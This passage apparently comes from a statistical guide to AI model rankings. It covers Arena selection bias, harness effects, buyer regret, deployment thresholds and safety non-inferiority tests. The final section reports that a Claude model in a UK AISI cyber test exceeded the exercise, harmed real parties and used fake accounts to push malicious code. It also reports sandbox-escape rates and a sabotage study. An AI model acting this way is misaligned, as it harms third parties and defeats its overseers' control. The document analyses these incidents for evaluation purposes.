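| Open models' share of data | 8.9% for fully open-source models | 40.9% for all open models |
| Training on Arena data | Relative gain of up to 112% | Measured on ArenaHard, not on Arena |

The two figures for the gain measure different things. LMArena simulated identical versions, so its 11-point gain is due entirely to luck. The table of expected gains implies 14 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, or about 12 if three in ten votes are ties. The paper's appendix gives 18 because it uses the approximation √(2 ln *N*), which is too high for these numbers of versions.

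The paper's 50-point gain comes from a simulation in which the versions differ in quality. To gain that much from 20 versions, the measured scores must have a standard deviation of 27 points. If each version had 3,000 votes, only about three of the 50 points would be luck. A summary box in the paper gives a larger gain of about 100 points from ten versions, which would require a standard deviation of 65. Only 26 points separated first place from tenth in Arena's late-November table. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the choice of variance determines the whole result, and that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

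That objection is right about the accuracy of a score, but private testing can still give one company an advantage over another. If two companies have equally good sets of versions and only one can test them on Arena before release, that company will usually release the version Arena's voters prefer, while the other has to guess.

LMArena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere from January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It does not compare Cohere with Meta, for which the paper counted 43. Some of Cohere's tests were part of the study. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models, so the practice was widespread.

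The disagreement about the rules is narrower than it looks. LMArena had published rules on pre-release testing, but it promised in its response that a future version would "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple variants. The disagreement about open models comes mostly from different definitions of "open". The paper's 8.9% leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download but which have more restrictive licences. Adding their 29.7% gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

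LMArena is right that the training experiment does not measure a gain on the live arena. But the experiment does show that training on Arena conversations can help a model on similar requests without helping it on a general test. Both sides agree that developers test several versions of a model privately, and that LMArena publishes results only for publicly available models and shows the best models more often.

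### Arena's current rules and income

The October 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several versions of a model anonymously. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each, unless the developer withdraws it first, and shares the results privately. The rules set no fixed limit on the number of versions and do not require anyone to disclose that number or the unpublished scores. But once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test and will publish the score.

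A developer can also have a score published up to two weeks before the model's general release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until Arena can retest it. The April 2026 rules also said developers could choose a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before every request, but Arena has since dropped that sentence.

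In 2025, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The "preliminary" label it introduced that September applies to any model it tested anonymously before release, however many versions there were. But LMArena removes the label once there are "enough" new votes, and its rules don't give a number.

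Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a strict limit on private versions, for example three at a time. Arena has adopted neither, but it has met their request for a public list of retired models, which LMArena started in June 2025. An earlier version of the rules let developers receive up to 20% of the votes from their private tests. Under the current rules, Arena shares an unspecified amount of conversation data from these tests to help developers improve their models.

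Companies that Arena ranks can also be its customers, because it earns its revenue by selling detailed performance analysis to AI laboratories and other businesses. Constantin reports that its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, more than three times the December figure. These sales do not show that any score is biased. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, which allows outside checks, but Singh and colleagues found that the released data leave out private tests.

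### Removing a model from the ranking

A Bradley–Terry score summarises a model's results against all its opponents, so it can depend on which opponents it faced. Suppose three models have 100 decisive votes on each pair. A beats B 52 to 48, B beats C 70 to 30, and A and C win 50 each. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry order is the order of total wins, so B comes first with 118 wins, followed by A with 102 and C with 80. B leads A by about 38 points because it does unusually well against C. If C and its votes are removed, A comes first, although the votes between A and B haven't changed.

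Oyarhoseini and colleagues looked for the model whose removal would disturb each ranking most, then deleted all its votes.

| Dataset | Votes deleted | Models that moved | Largest move | Fall in Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places | 0.030 |
| Chatbot Arena, language model | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places | 0.023 |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places | 0.050 |
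| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places | 0.091 |
| MT-bench, experts | 30.3% | 0 | 0 places | 0 |

On Chatbot Arena with human votes, a fall of 0.03 means about 29 of the 1,953 pairs among the other 63 models changed order. These are worst cases, and part of the effect comes from losing votes. Deleting 6.2% of votes at random would typically move the gap between two models by about a quarter of its standard error, enough to reorder some models with similar scores.

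The test is also harsher than retiring a model from Arena. Arena explained in August 2025 that it still uses votes involving models it no longer lists, because they contain information about the remaining ones. The problem with retirement is that a retired model gets no new votes while the requests keep changing. The share of Arena's requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that was good at other languages would get no credit for that change.

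Singh and colleagues simulated an extreme case with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but 20% on the second. As the simulation shifted comparisons from the first kind to the second, retiring D halfway through changed the final order. Retirement can also leave groups of models with few comparisons between them. If models in two groups are never compared with each other, or one group wins every comparison with the other, the ordinary Bradley–Terry method cannot give finite scores that place both groups on one scale.

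By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing on LMArena, though its code listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88 to 89% of open ones. LMArena clearly didn't disclose most of these cases, but the difference between proprietary and open models is modest and may exist because more of the open models were older or weaker.

### Choosing the best result on a static benchmark

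Developers can also select results when the set of questions is fixed. A developer can test ten checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and publish only the best result. Suppose the ten are equally good and any two disagree on 10% of 500 questions. The highest score will then be about 1.5 points above their average. That is less than the 2.8 points for ten models with separate question sets, because the checkpoints share most of their successes and failures. Choosing a checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its score on another removes the bias.

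The number of attempts can matter much more. If a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly and gets two independent attempts, at least one will be right 84% of the time. It would then appear to beat a model that scores 75% with one attempt. Scoring the better of two attempts is fair for a programmer whose tests can identify the correct one, but not for someone who has to guess which answer to use.

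For agents, the developer also chooses the harness, the software around the model. On 9 June 2026, GPT-5.5 held both first and third place on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, scoring 83.4% with the Codex CLI harness and 78.2% with Terminus 2. Claude Opus 4.8 was second with 78.9%, so GPT-5.5 ranked above or below it depending on the harness.

Controlled comparisons of harnesses mostly find small differences in success and large ones in cost. Arena and researchers at UC Berkeley tested seven models in each of three harnesses. *HarnessTax* (2026) reports that success rates barely changed, while costs differed by up to five times. *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 passed about 97% of the tasks in all three harnesses, but cost twice as much to run in Claude Code as in the simpler Pi. Such a high score leaves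 little room for a better harness to help, so harder tasks are a stronger test.

*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a test of three harnesses by researchers at Shandong University. On nearly 500 software tasks, the simplest and the most elaborate harnesses had success rates equivalent to within five points, and the third did worse. Switching harnesses changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same set-up. If a developer tries three harnesses once each and publishes the best result, that result may therefore be the best mostly by luck.

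Small average differences can hide large ones on particular tasks. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks with Anthropic's own harness and with a neutral one. The model scored 1.25 points lower overall with Anthropic's harness, with an interval from 10.0 points lower to 7.5 points higher. It scored 9 points lower on 61 tasks involving existing programs and 23.7 points higher on 19 contest problems, though Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) found differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses on 50 tasks, while the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

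Other researchers think the harness matters much more. *How good is your harness?* finds that choosing the best harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 improves scores about as much as choosing the best model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. The results probably depend on which harnesses and tasks researchers include, since a poor harness makes the best one look more valuable. Even by the smaller estimates, the harness can change scores by several points, enough to reorder close competitors. A ranking of agents should therefore name the harness, as Arena does for some entries on its coding leaderboard.

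### Questions to ask of a published rank

- **How many versions did the developer test, and who decided which result to publish?** If nobody will say, subtract the printed margin of error as a rough allowance for luck. If Google had picked Gemini 4 Carbon from 27 equally good versions and all its votes came from that test, luck alone would explain its seven-point lead over Argon in late November. There is no evidence that this happened.

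- **How many of the votes came after the choice?** A score based only on votes cast after release has no inflation from private testing. For a static benchmark, ask for a result on questions the developer did not use to choose the version.

- **Can a customer get exactly what was tested?** Check the model's version, reasoning level, system prompt and harness. A difference in any of them means the score belongs to a different product.

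- **Did the competitors get the same number of attempts and the same freedom to choose settings?** If one developer tuned its prompt while an outside tester ran the others with default settings, the comparison favours the first. Ask for the cost per solved task as well, since extra attempts and elaborate harnesses can be expensive.

- **Which models are missing?** For two close models, look at their direct comparisons, and recalculate the ranking without each major opponent in turn. If the order depends on one opponent, find out what kinds of request that opponent handles unusually well or badly.

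- **Who produced the ranking, and who pays them?** A financial interest is a reason to look for data that outsiders can check, whether it belongs to the operator, a developer or a critic.

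## Choosing a model or setting a deployment threshold

A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records may have to decide which model to buy, which few to test first, and whether any of them is good enough to use. To pick one model, it needs to know how much worse each candidate might be than the best. A shortlist only has to include the best model or one nearly as good, and including a weak model only adds some testing. The decision to deploy depends on whether the chosen model meets a fixed standard on the hospital's own work, regardless of how other models score.

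### What a wrong pick costs

The regret of a choice is the quality of the best available option minus the quality of the one chosen. Suppose model A truly leads model B by two points on Arena's scale. Against an opponent as strong as B, A wins 50.3% of decisive votes and B wins 50.0%. If a buyer choosing between them picks B, the regret is 0.3 percentage points of win rate, or about three decisive votes in a thousand.

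When two models are close, a wrong pick is likely but cheap. When one is far ahead, a wrong pick is expensive but rare. If the buyer takes whichever model has the higher measured score, the average regret is

*d* × Φ(−*d*/*s*)

where *d* is the true lead, *s* is the standard error of the measured difference, and Φ(−*d*/*s*) is the chance that noise reverses the order. This is largest when the true lead is about three-quarters of a standard error, and it never exceeds 0.17*s*. For the top two models in Arena's September table, *s* was about 3.3 points, so the average regret was at most 0.6 points, or 0.08 percentage points of win rate. Establishing which of them was better would have taken some 340,000 comparisons, but a buyer who only cared about the preferences of Arena's voters could safely have taken either.

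The same reasoning applies to the top of SWE-bench Verified. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that six entries solved at most 14 fewer of the 500 tasks than the two tied leaders, and that there was too little evidence to separate any of 29 pairs of leading entries. By the measured scores, a buyer who chose the eighth-ranked entry would give up at most 2.8 percentage points, and a lower price could easily make up for that.

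### The indifference margin

An indifference margin, δ, is the largest difference between two models that the decision-maker treats as no difference, and it should be based on costs. *RealSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on realistic user requests, gives an average cost per task of 16.1 cents for Qwen3.7 Plus and 6.5 cents for MiMo V2.5 Pro. If a solved task is worth $5 to a company, Qwen must solve at least 1.9 more tasks in every hundred to cover its extra cost of 9.6 cents per task. The company could therefore set δ at about two percentage points when deciding whether to pay for Qwen.

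An ordinary one-sided test asks whether the data rule out a lead of zero or less. With a margin, they have to rule out a lead of δ or less:

*z* = (measured lead − δ) / standard error

In the earlier example, model A scored 81.6% and model B scored 78.4% on the same 500 questions, with a standard error of 1.4 points for the difference. Without a margin, *z* is 2.3 and the p-value is 0.01, so A is significantly better. With a margin of two points, *z* falls to 0.85 and the p-value rises to 0.20. A is probably better than B, but the data don't show that it is better by enough to matter.

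They don't show that the models are practically equal either. To show that, the whole 90% interval for the difference would have to lie between −2 and 2 points, but it runs from 0.9 to 5.5. Requiring a two-point margin also raises the number of questions needed. Showing that a true lead of five points exceeds two takes as many questions as showing that a true lead of three exceeds zero, which is 2.8 times as many as showing that a true lead of five exceeds zero.

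In July 2026, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* showed this effect on MMLU, where a margin of two percentage points made the rank intervals of clearly separated models overlap. Neuhof and Benjamini advise setting the margin in advance from knowledge of the task, or choosing it on one part of the data and testing on another. Someone who chooses the margin after seeing the results can make almost any lead look important or trivial.

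### Equal on average, different on the task

A model with small regret on a public ranking can have large regret on a particular task. Suppose models A and B both score 80% on a test that is half contracts and half emails. A gets 90% of the contracts and 70% of the emails right, and B gets 70% of the contracts and 90% of the emails right. A buyer with the same mix of work loses nothing by picking either model, but a law firm that only handles contracts loses 20 percentage points of accuracy by picking B.

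Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, looked for such differences among six models in four fields. Language models wrote 25 questions per field and judged the answers. These are the places of the top three models overall:

| Field | Gemini Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Code explanation | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Legal analysis | 1 | 2 | 3 |
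| Mathematics | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| All four together | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Kendall's tau between the rankings for two fields averaged only about 0.2. Apartsin and Aperstein conclude that a general leaderboard would lead users in three of the four fields to choose the wrong model. But Gemini Flash never ranked below third in the table, so it would have been a reasonable choice for someone with mixed work. Ranks alone don't show how much quality the other users would have lost.

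With 25 questions per field, some of the movement in rank is noise. GPT-4o-mini kept its first place in code explanation in only 60% of bootstrap samples. Its fall in mathematics is more convincing, since it came first there in only 0.1% of samples. Resampling questions does not test for bias in the judges, and the judges came from the same three companies as the models in the table. Apartsin and Aperstein found little self-preference in a related test on three fields.

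### Whether public rank predicts private performance

The closest thing to a direct test comes from the German public sector. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ranked 39 models on German-language administrative tasks in *MÖVE*, using public datasets and private ones they had built. They then ranked the models again on the public data alone.

| | Summaries | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
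| Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Average change in place | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Models that moved five places or more | 12 of 39 | 16 of 39 |
| Models in both top tens | 7 | 6 |

These correlations overstate how well public data predict private results, because the full ranking includes the public data. Public datasets made up half of the score for summaries and a third of the score for answering questions. If public and private scores vary equally from model to model, the correlation between the public and private parts is only about 0.7 in both cases. But one of the private datasets has only 40 examples, and noise in such a small set lowers the correlation even if the models' true abilities on public and private data match.

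*Code4Scene* (2026), a test of building three-dimensional scenes with code, found closer agreement between its 83 public cases and its full set of 170, which also includes the public cases. Among ten set-ups, no pair at least 0.02 apart in overall score changed order, although four such pairs did within individual sub-tasks. In *APEX-SWE* (2026), some models in the middle of the ranking moved by two places between the 50 public software tasks and the 200 that its developers hold back. Both comparisons involve more tasks of the same kind, so they provide little evidence for a buyer whose work is different.

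Benchmarks predict performance less well on tasks that differ more from the benchmark. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models on longer conversations in European languages. Its ranking had a tau of 0.60 with LMArena's, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond's and 0.00 with that of BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. The comparison included only five models, and two unrelated rankings of five models reach a tau of 0.60 or more about 12% of the time. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that tests of common sense predicted performance on some practical language tasks better than on others. Matching the subject of the test to the task rarely helped. For example, a test of social reasoning did not predict performance on social tasks especially well.

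Rewording the same tasks can change how models rank. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place on the original wording to second on *RealSWE*'s realistic requests, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus. The gap between them shifted by 3.7 percentage points in MiMo's favour, with an interval from 0.7 to 7.3. A buyer choosing between the two by the original ranking would have paid two and a half times as much per task for a model that was not measurably better.

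Public rankings therefore seem good enough to separate strong models from weak ones on similar work, but not to pick the best of several strong ones. None of these studies tracked how well a model performed at work after a buyer chose it. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) comes closer for programmers by scoring models on 731 tasks from public code and, separately, on 276 from start-ups' private code.

### Making a shortlist

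Leaving the best model off a shortlist is usually a worse mistake than testing one model too many, because later tests cannot correct the omission. In Dalerci and colleagues' study, a buyer who shortlisted the top ten models on public data would have missed three of the ten best at summarising and four of the ten best at answering questions, as judged by the full ranking. A shortlist should therefore start with the plausible winners and add any cheaper model that could be within the indifference margin of the best. Requirements such as where the data may go or which languages the model must handle come first, since a high score cannot make up for failing them.

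Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading most of their rankings as broad tiers. One model ranked first alone for summaries, but 16 were statistically tied for first at answering questions. The researchers suggest choosing among those 16 on other grounds, such as transparency or energy use, which varied by a factor of 63 across all the models. The size of a tier depends on how the operator combines the datasets. When the researchers weighted datasets by size instead of equally, the top tier for answering questions shrank from 16 models to four. The smaller tier is more precise mainly because it relies more on the large public datasets, which may be less relevant to a German ministry's needs.

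### Why a rank is a poor threshold

A rank shows how many models scored higher, so it cannot show whether a model is good enough. When a task is too hard for every model, even the top five are not good enough to use, whereas the model ranked fiftieth may do an easy task well.

A rule that a model "must be in the top five" also becomes stricter whenever a better model is added to the leaderboard. When Claude Fable 5 fell to sixth on Arena in November, a company with that rule would have had to replace it, even though it did the company's work as well as before. The rule becomes more lenient when the leaderboard's operator retires leading models.

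A minimum Arena score is steadier, but the score still measures performance relative to other models and depends on how the operator calculates it. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1527 on 23 November with the style adjustment. A day later, DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) reported a score of 1539, apparently from the version without the adjustment. The model would have missed a threshold of 1530 in the first table but met it in the second.

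Accuracy on a static benchmark is an absolute score, but it applies only to that benchmark's questions. On *APEX-SWE*, models solved an average of 40.7% of the public tasks and 27.9% of the held-back ones. Cognition's SWE-1.6 Preview ranked third on both sets, with 52.7% and 31.7%, so it would have met a 40% threshold on the public tasks but missed it on the held-back ones. On *RealSWE*, all seven models lost between 10% and 16% of their original scores, so a model that scored 60% on the original tasks would drop to between 50% and 54%.

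### A rule of at least 90% correct

Suppose the hospital will deploy a model only if it is confident that at least 90% of its summaries are correct. The model gets 460 of 500 right, or 92%. The hospital needs a one-sided lower bound, a value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% confidence. The usual formula is

*p* − 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at 0.92 and *n* at 500, this gives 90.0%, and the model passes by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

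The Wilson bound gives a different verdict:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *z* at 1.645, the Wilson lower bound is 89.8%, so the model fails the 90% threshold. The two methods differ because the usual formula calculates the standard error from the observed accuracy of 92%, which gives 1.21 points. The Wilson method tests whether a model with a true accuracy of exactly 90% could plausibly score 92%. The standard error for that model is 1.34 points, which puts 92% 1.49 standard errors above 90%, short of the required 1.645.

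The Wilson bound is the better choice because the usual formula fails near 100%. For ten right answers out of ten, the Wilson bound gives a lower bound of 79%, while the usual formula gives 100%. The hospital should choose its method before the test. With 500 questions, the Wilson bound requires 462 correct answers.

If the model kept scoring exactly 92%, about 610 questions would raise its lower Wilson bound to 90%. That is too few for planning, because a model with a true accuracy of 92% scores below 92% about half the time. The next table shows how many questions give a model an 80% chance of passing.

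| True accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 91% | 5,400 |
| 92% | 1,300 |
| 93% | 560 |
| 95% | 180 |

With only 500 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 92% has about a 40% chance of passing. After a near miss, the hospital should run a new test whose size is fixed in advance instead of adding 100 questions and recalculating, because repeated checks raise the chance that an inadequate model passes.

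### Setting the confidence level from costs

The hospital need not require 95% confidence. The right level depends on how much worse it is to deploy a model that is below the standard than to reject one that meets it. If the first mistake is *r* times as bad as the second, the hospital should deploy only when its confidence that the model meets the standard is above *r*/(*r* + 1).

| Cost of wrongly deploying, compared with wrongly rejecting | Confidence needed | Wilson bound for 460 of 500 | Deploy? |
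|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 80% | 90.9% | Yes |
| 19 times | 95% | 89.8% | No |
| 99 times | 99% | 88.7% | No |

If every accuracy seemed equally likely before the test, 460 correct answers out of 500 leave about a 7% chance that the model's true accuracy is below 90%. Deploying is then the better choice as long as wrongly deploying does less than about 13 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting. A hospital might accept that risk for summaries that a doctor checks anyway, but not for summaries that go straight into a patient's file.

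This calculation treats 89.9% as a failure and 90.1% as a success. If each error adds about the same cost, the hospital can multiply the expected number of errors by that cost and compare the total with the cost of its present system. It also needs to know which errors make up the other 8%, because a missing allergy matters more than a misspelt street name. Rare, serious failures need their own threshold, as is usual in safety tests. Work without supervision may require a model to be right every time it repeats a task.

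### How people use rankings

Buyers in the German public sector seldom rely on systematic tests. Dalerci and colleagues, who work for Bundesdruckerei, the federal printing company, observe that buyers are often swayed by media coverage of new models and a preference for certain countries of origin. Rankings can still influence buyers indirectly, because developers cite them. A buyer who signs a two-year contract because of a model's rank assumes that the model will stay close to the best for two years, or that falling behind won't matter much. Zhang, in *LMArena*, a company profile for investors, cites a 2024 survey by Scale AI in which 72% of enterprises developing AI systems ran their own evaluations. LMArena has planned to sell private arenas, where a company's own experts vote on responses to its own requests.

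Developers often quote a high place on Arena in press releases, according to Zhang. Such an announcement is accurate if the rank was correct that day, but a reader who chooses a model months later needs the rank to still be correct. Developers are also most eager to quote a rank when a model is new, and new models have few votes and wide margins of error. When developers use private test scores to choose which version to release, an unstable order does little harm if the versions are nearly equal, because the chosen version will be almost as good as the best one.

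A router sends each request to the model that it predicts will answer best. Prompt-to-Leaderboard can be used for this because it learns from Arena's past votes to predict which model people would prefer for a given request. Routing by such predictions assumes that preferences on old requests carry over to similar new ones and that the models behind the names have not changed. A router does not need a stable overall ranking, but it does need reliable rankings for particular kinds of request, and each of these is based on less data. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) fits 389 Bradley–Terry rankings and estimates how likely each vote is to have come from each of them. If the votes were divided equally among the rankings, with each vote counting toward only one, each ranking's margins of error would be about 20 times as wide as those of a single ranking based on all the votes.

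Prediction markets on model rankings must settle on one winner at a fixed time, however small its lead. DeFi Rate describes contracts on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket that pay out according to Arena's text ranking without the style adjustment. For December 2026, Kalshi will check which model is first at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the 31st, and Polymarket will check which company is first at noon. Kalshi breaks ties by score, then by number of votes, then by release date. Polymarket uses the unrounded score and then alphabetical order. Traders, who put $36.3 million into Polymarket's contract for December 2025, only have to guess what the table will show, so the ranking doesn't have to be stable or even meaningful for them to use it.

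In these contracts, the leading company has changed less often than the leading model. From August 2025 to October 2026, the winning company on Polymarket changed only twice, from Google to Anthropic in February 2026 and back to Google that October. Over the same 15 months, five models won on Kalshi, and in three of those months none of the models Kalshi listed came first.

Another Kalshi contract depends on which company's model leads LiveBench's coding table at the end of December. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, two points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Traders gave Anthropic nearly a 60% chance of winning, while a panel of eight experts gave it 35%, mainly because new models could arrive before the deadline. Part of the lead may also be due to chance. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck inflated the top score on LiveBench's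 140-task language test by 1.9 points.

Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* describes a betting contract that pays out if any model reaches a given Arena score before the deadline. One score that is high by chance is enough to trigger the payout, and every new model or update adds another chance of that happening. A company that wants a reliable model should instead require the lower end of the score's uncertainty interval to exceed the threshold at one planned check.

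### Testing two or three models on one's own questions

1. Write down the indifference margin, the minimum standard and the costs of the two mistakes before seeing any results. Decide who will judge the answers and what counts as correct.

2. Draw about 200 requests at random from real work, and leave out any that someone used to tune the prompts. Take no more than one or two from the same document or customer. Give every model the same requests, with the settings and instructions that it would have in use.

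3. Compare the models request by request. If two models disagree on 20% of 200 questions, the standard error of their difference is about 3.2 points. Picking the higher scorer then costs at most about half a point of accuracy on average, or about 0.8 points with three models. If the measured difference is smaller than the indifference margin, take the cheaper model.

4. Collect more questions only if someone needs proof that one model is better, for instance to justify a higher price. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, again with 20% disagreement. The last column allows for the three comparisons among three models. With 10% disagreement, half as many are enough.

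| True difference | Questions, two models | Questions, three models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 160 | 210 |
| 5 points | 630 | 840 |
| 3 points | 1,700 | 2,300 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 5,200 |

5. Test the chosen model against the minimum standard on new questions, because its score in the first round is partly luck. For a 90% standard, plan on 560 questions if the first round suggests a true accuracy of about 93%, and 1,300 if it suggests 92%. Read the errors as well as counting them.

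6. Keep the questions private, and repeat the test when the developer changes the model or the organisation's work changes. A new model at the top of a public ranking is a reason to run it on the same questions, and to switch only if it is better by more than the margin.

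## Comparing models on safety

A model that writes slightly worse summaries makes every task a little worse for its users, whereas a model that occasionally deletes patient records does serious harm on rare occasions. Safety comparisons therefore depend on counting failures, which are usually few.

Failures also differ greatly in the harm they do. Suppose model A leaves a stray file behind in 2% of tasks, which costs €1 to clean up, and model B wipes a database in 0.01% of tasks, which costs €1 million. A fails 200 times as often, but its failures cost an average of €0.02 per task, while B's cost €100. In a test of 1,000 tasks, B would have a 90% chance of not failing once.

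The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. The failure rate is very imprecise, with a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 35%, but even the lower end is alarming for failures this severe.

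Anthropic's own audit found a far lower rate. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six of 141,006 evaluation runs, or one run in 23,500. The two rates come from different models, tasks and definitions of failure, so they cannot support a ranking. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts its search had missed. Six runs would barely change an average over 141,006, yet after disclosing such incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

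### What zero failures can show

If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. For small *p*, the answer is close to

*p* = 3/*n*

If a model has no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. A model with no failures in 300 trials could therefore still fail 1% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.01% takes 30,000. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

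A score of zero can be much stronger evidence of safety for one model than for another. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. UK AISI reports that they found no sabotage by any model. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused certain tasks. If a model refuses half of 300 tasks, only 150 give it an opportunity for sabotage, and the upper limit on its sabotage rate rises to 2%. The testers could also read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5, so they may have been less likely to notice subtle sabotage by GPT-5.

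### Non-inferiority

Developers often want to show that a new model is no less safe than an old one. Finding no significant difference doesn't show this, just as it doesn't show that two models are equal in quality. Suppose the old model fails 1 of 100 scenarios and the new one fails 5. The difference isn't significant, but the new model's failure rate could plausibly be almost 8 percentage points higher.

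A non-inferiority test, which comes from drug trials, starts by assuming that the new model is worse by at least a margin Δ. The new model passes only if the data rule this out:

(new failure rate − old failure rate) + 1.645 × SE < Δ

Here SE is the standard error of the difference, and 1.645 gives a one-sided test at the 5% level. A developer who collects too little data fails to prove the claim with this test, but could use an ordinary test to announce that there was no difference.

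The margin Δ should reflect how much extra harm is acceptable. One percentage point sounds strict, but if the old model fails 0.1% of the time, it allows an elevenfold increase. A developer might instead want to rule out a doubling of the failure rate. If both models in fact fail equally often, an 80% chance of passing requires roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/Δ²

| Failure rate of both models | Margin (a doubling) | Scenarios per model |
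|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 point | 1,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 12,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 points | 123,000 |

In each row, that means about 12 expected failures per model. For very rare failures, such a test may be too expensive to run, in which case the developer has to rely on harder scenarios that provoke failures more often.

Claims of this kind are common in product announcements. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the two versions' safeguards equally robust. The number of blocked requests can't show whether the safeguards are equally robust. Showing that would require sending both versions the same dangerous requests and finding that Fable 5.2 lets through at most Δ more of them.

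### Anthropic's sandbox results

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic tested how often its models would use material from outside a sandbox. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results and a total of more than 1,800 scenarios. The counts and margins below assume that each model ran once in 1,800 independent scenarios.

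| Model | Used outside material | Approximate count | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 | ±0.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 | ±0.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 | ±1.0 points |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 | ±2.3 points |

Mythos 5 is clearly the least safe of the four on this test. A few dozen scenarios per model would have been enough to distinguish it from Mythos 5.2. Sonnet 5.5 also has a significantly higher rate than Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, even after Holm's correction for all six pairs.

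Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios. The difference of 0.2 points has a standard error of 0.59, so it is well within the range of chance. To detect it with 80% power would take

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967)/0.002²

or about 121,000 scenarios per model, 67 times as many as Anthropic ran. A paired comparison would need fewer. If half of each model's failures came in scenarios where the other model failed too, about 63,000 would do.

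With a non-inferiority margin of one point, Mythos 5.2 passes against Opus 5.5 because it is at most 0.8 points worse, but Opus 5.5 fails against Mythos 5.2 because it could be 1.2 points worse. This does not prove that Mythos 5.2 is safer, since it could still be up to 0.8 points worse. With a margin of half a point, neither model would pass.

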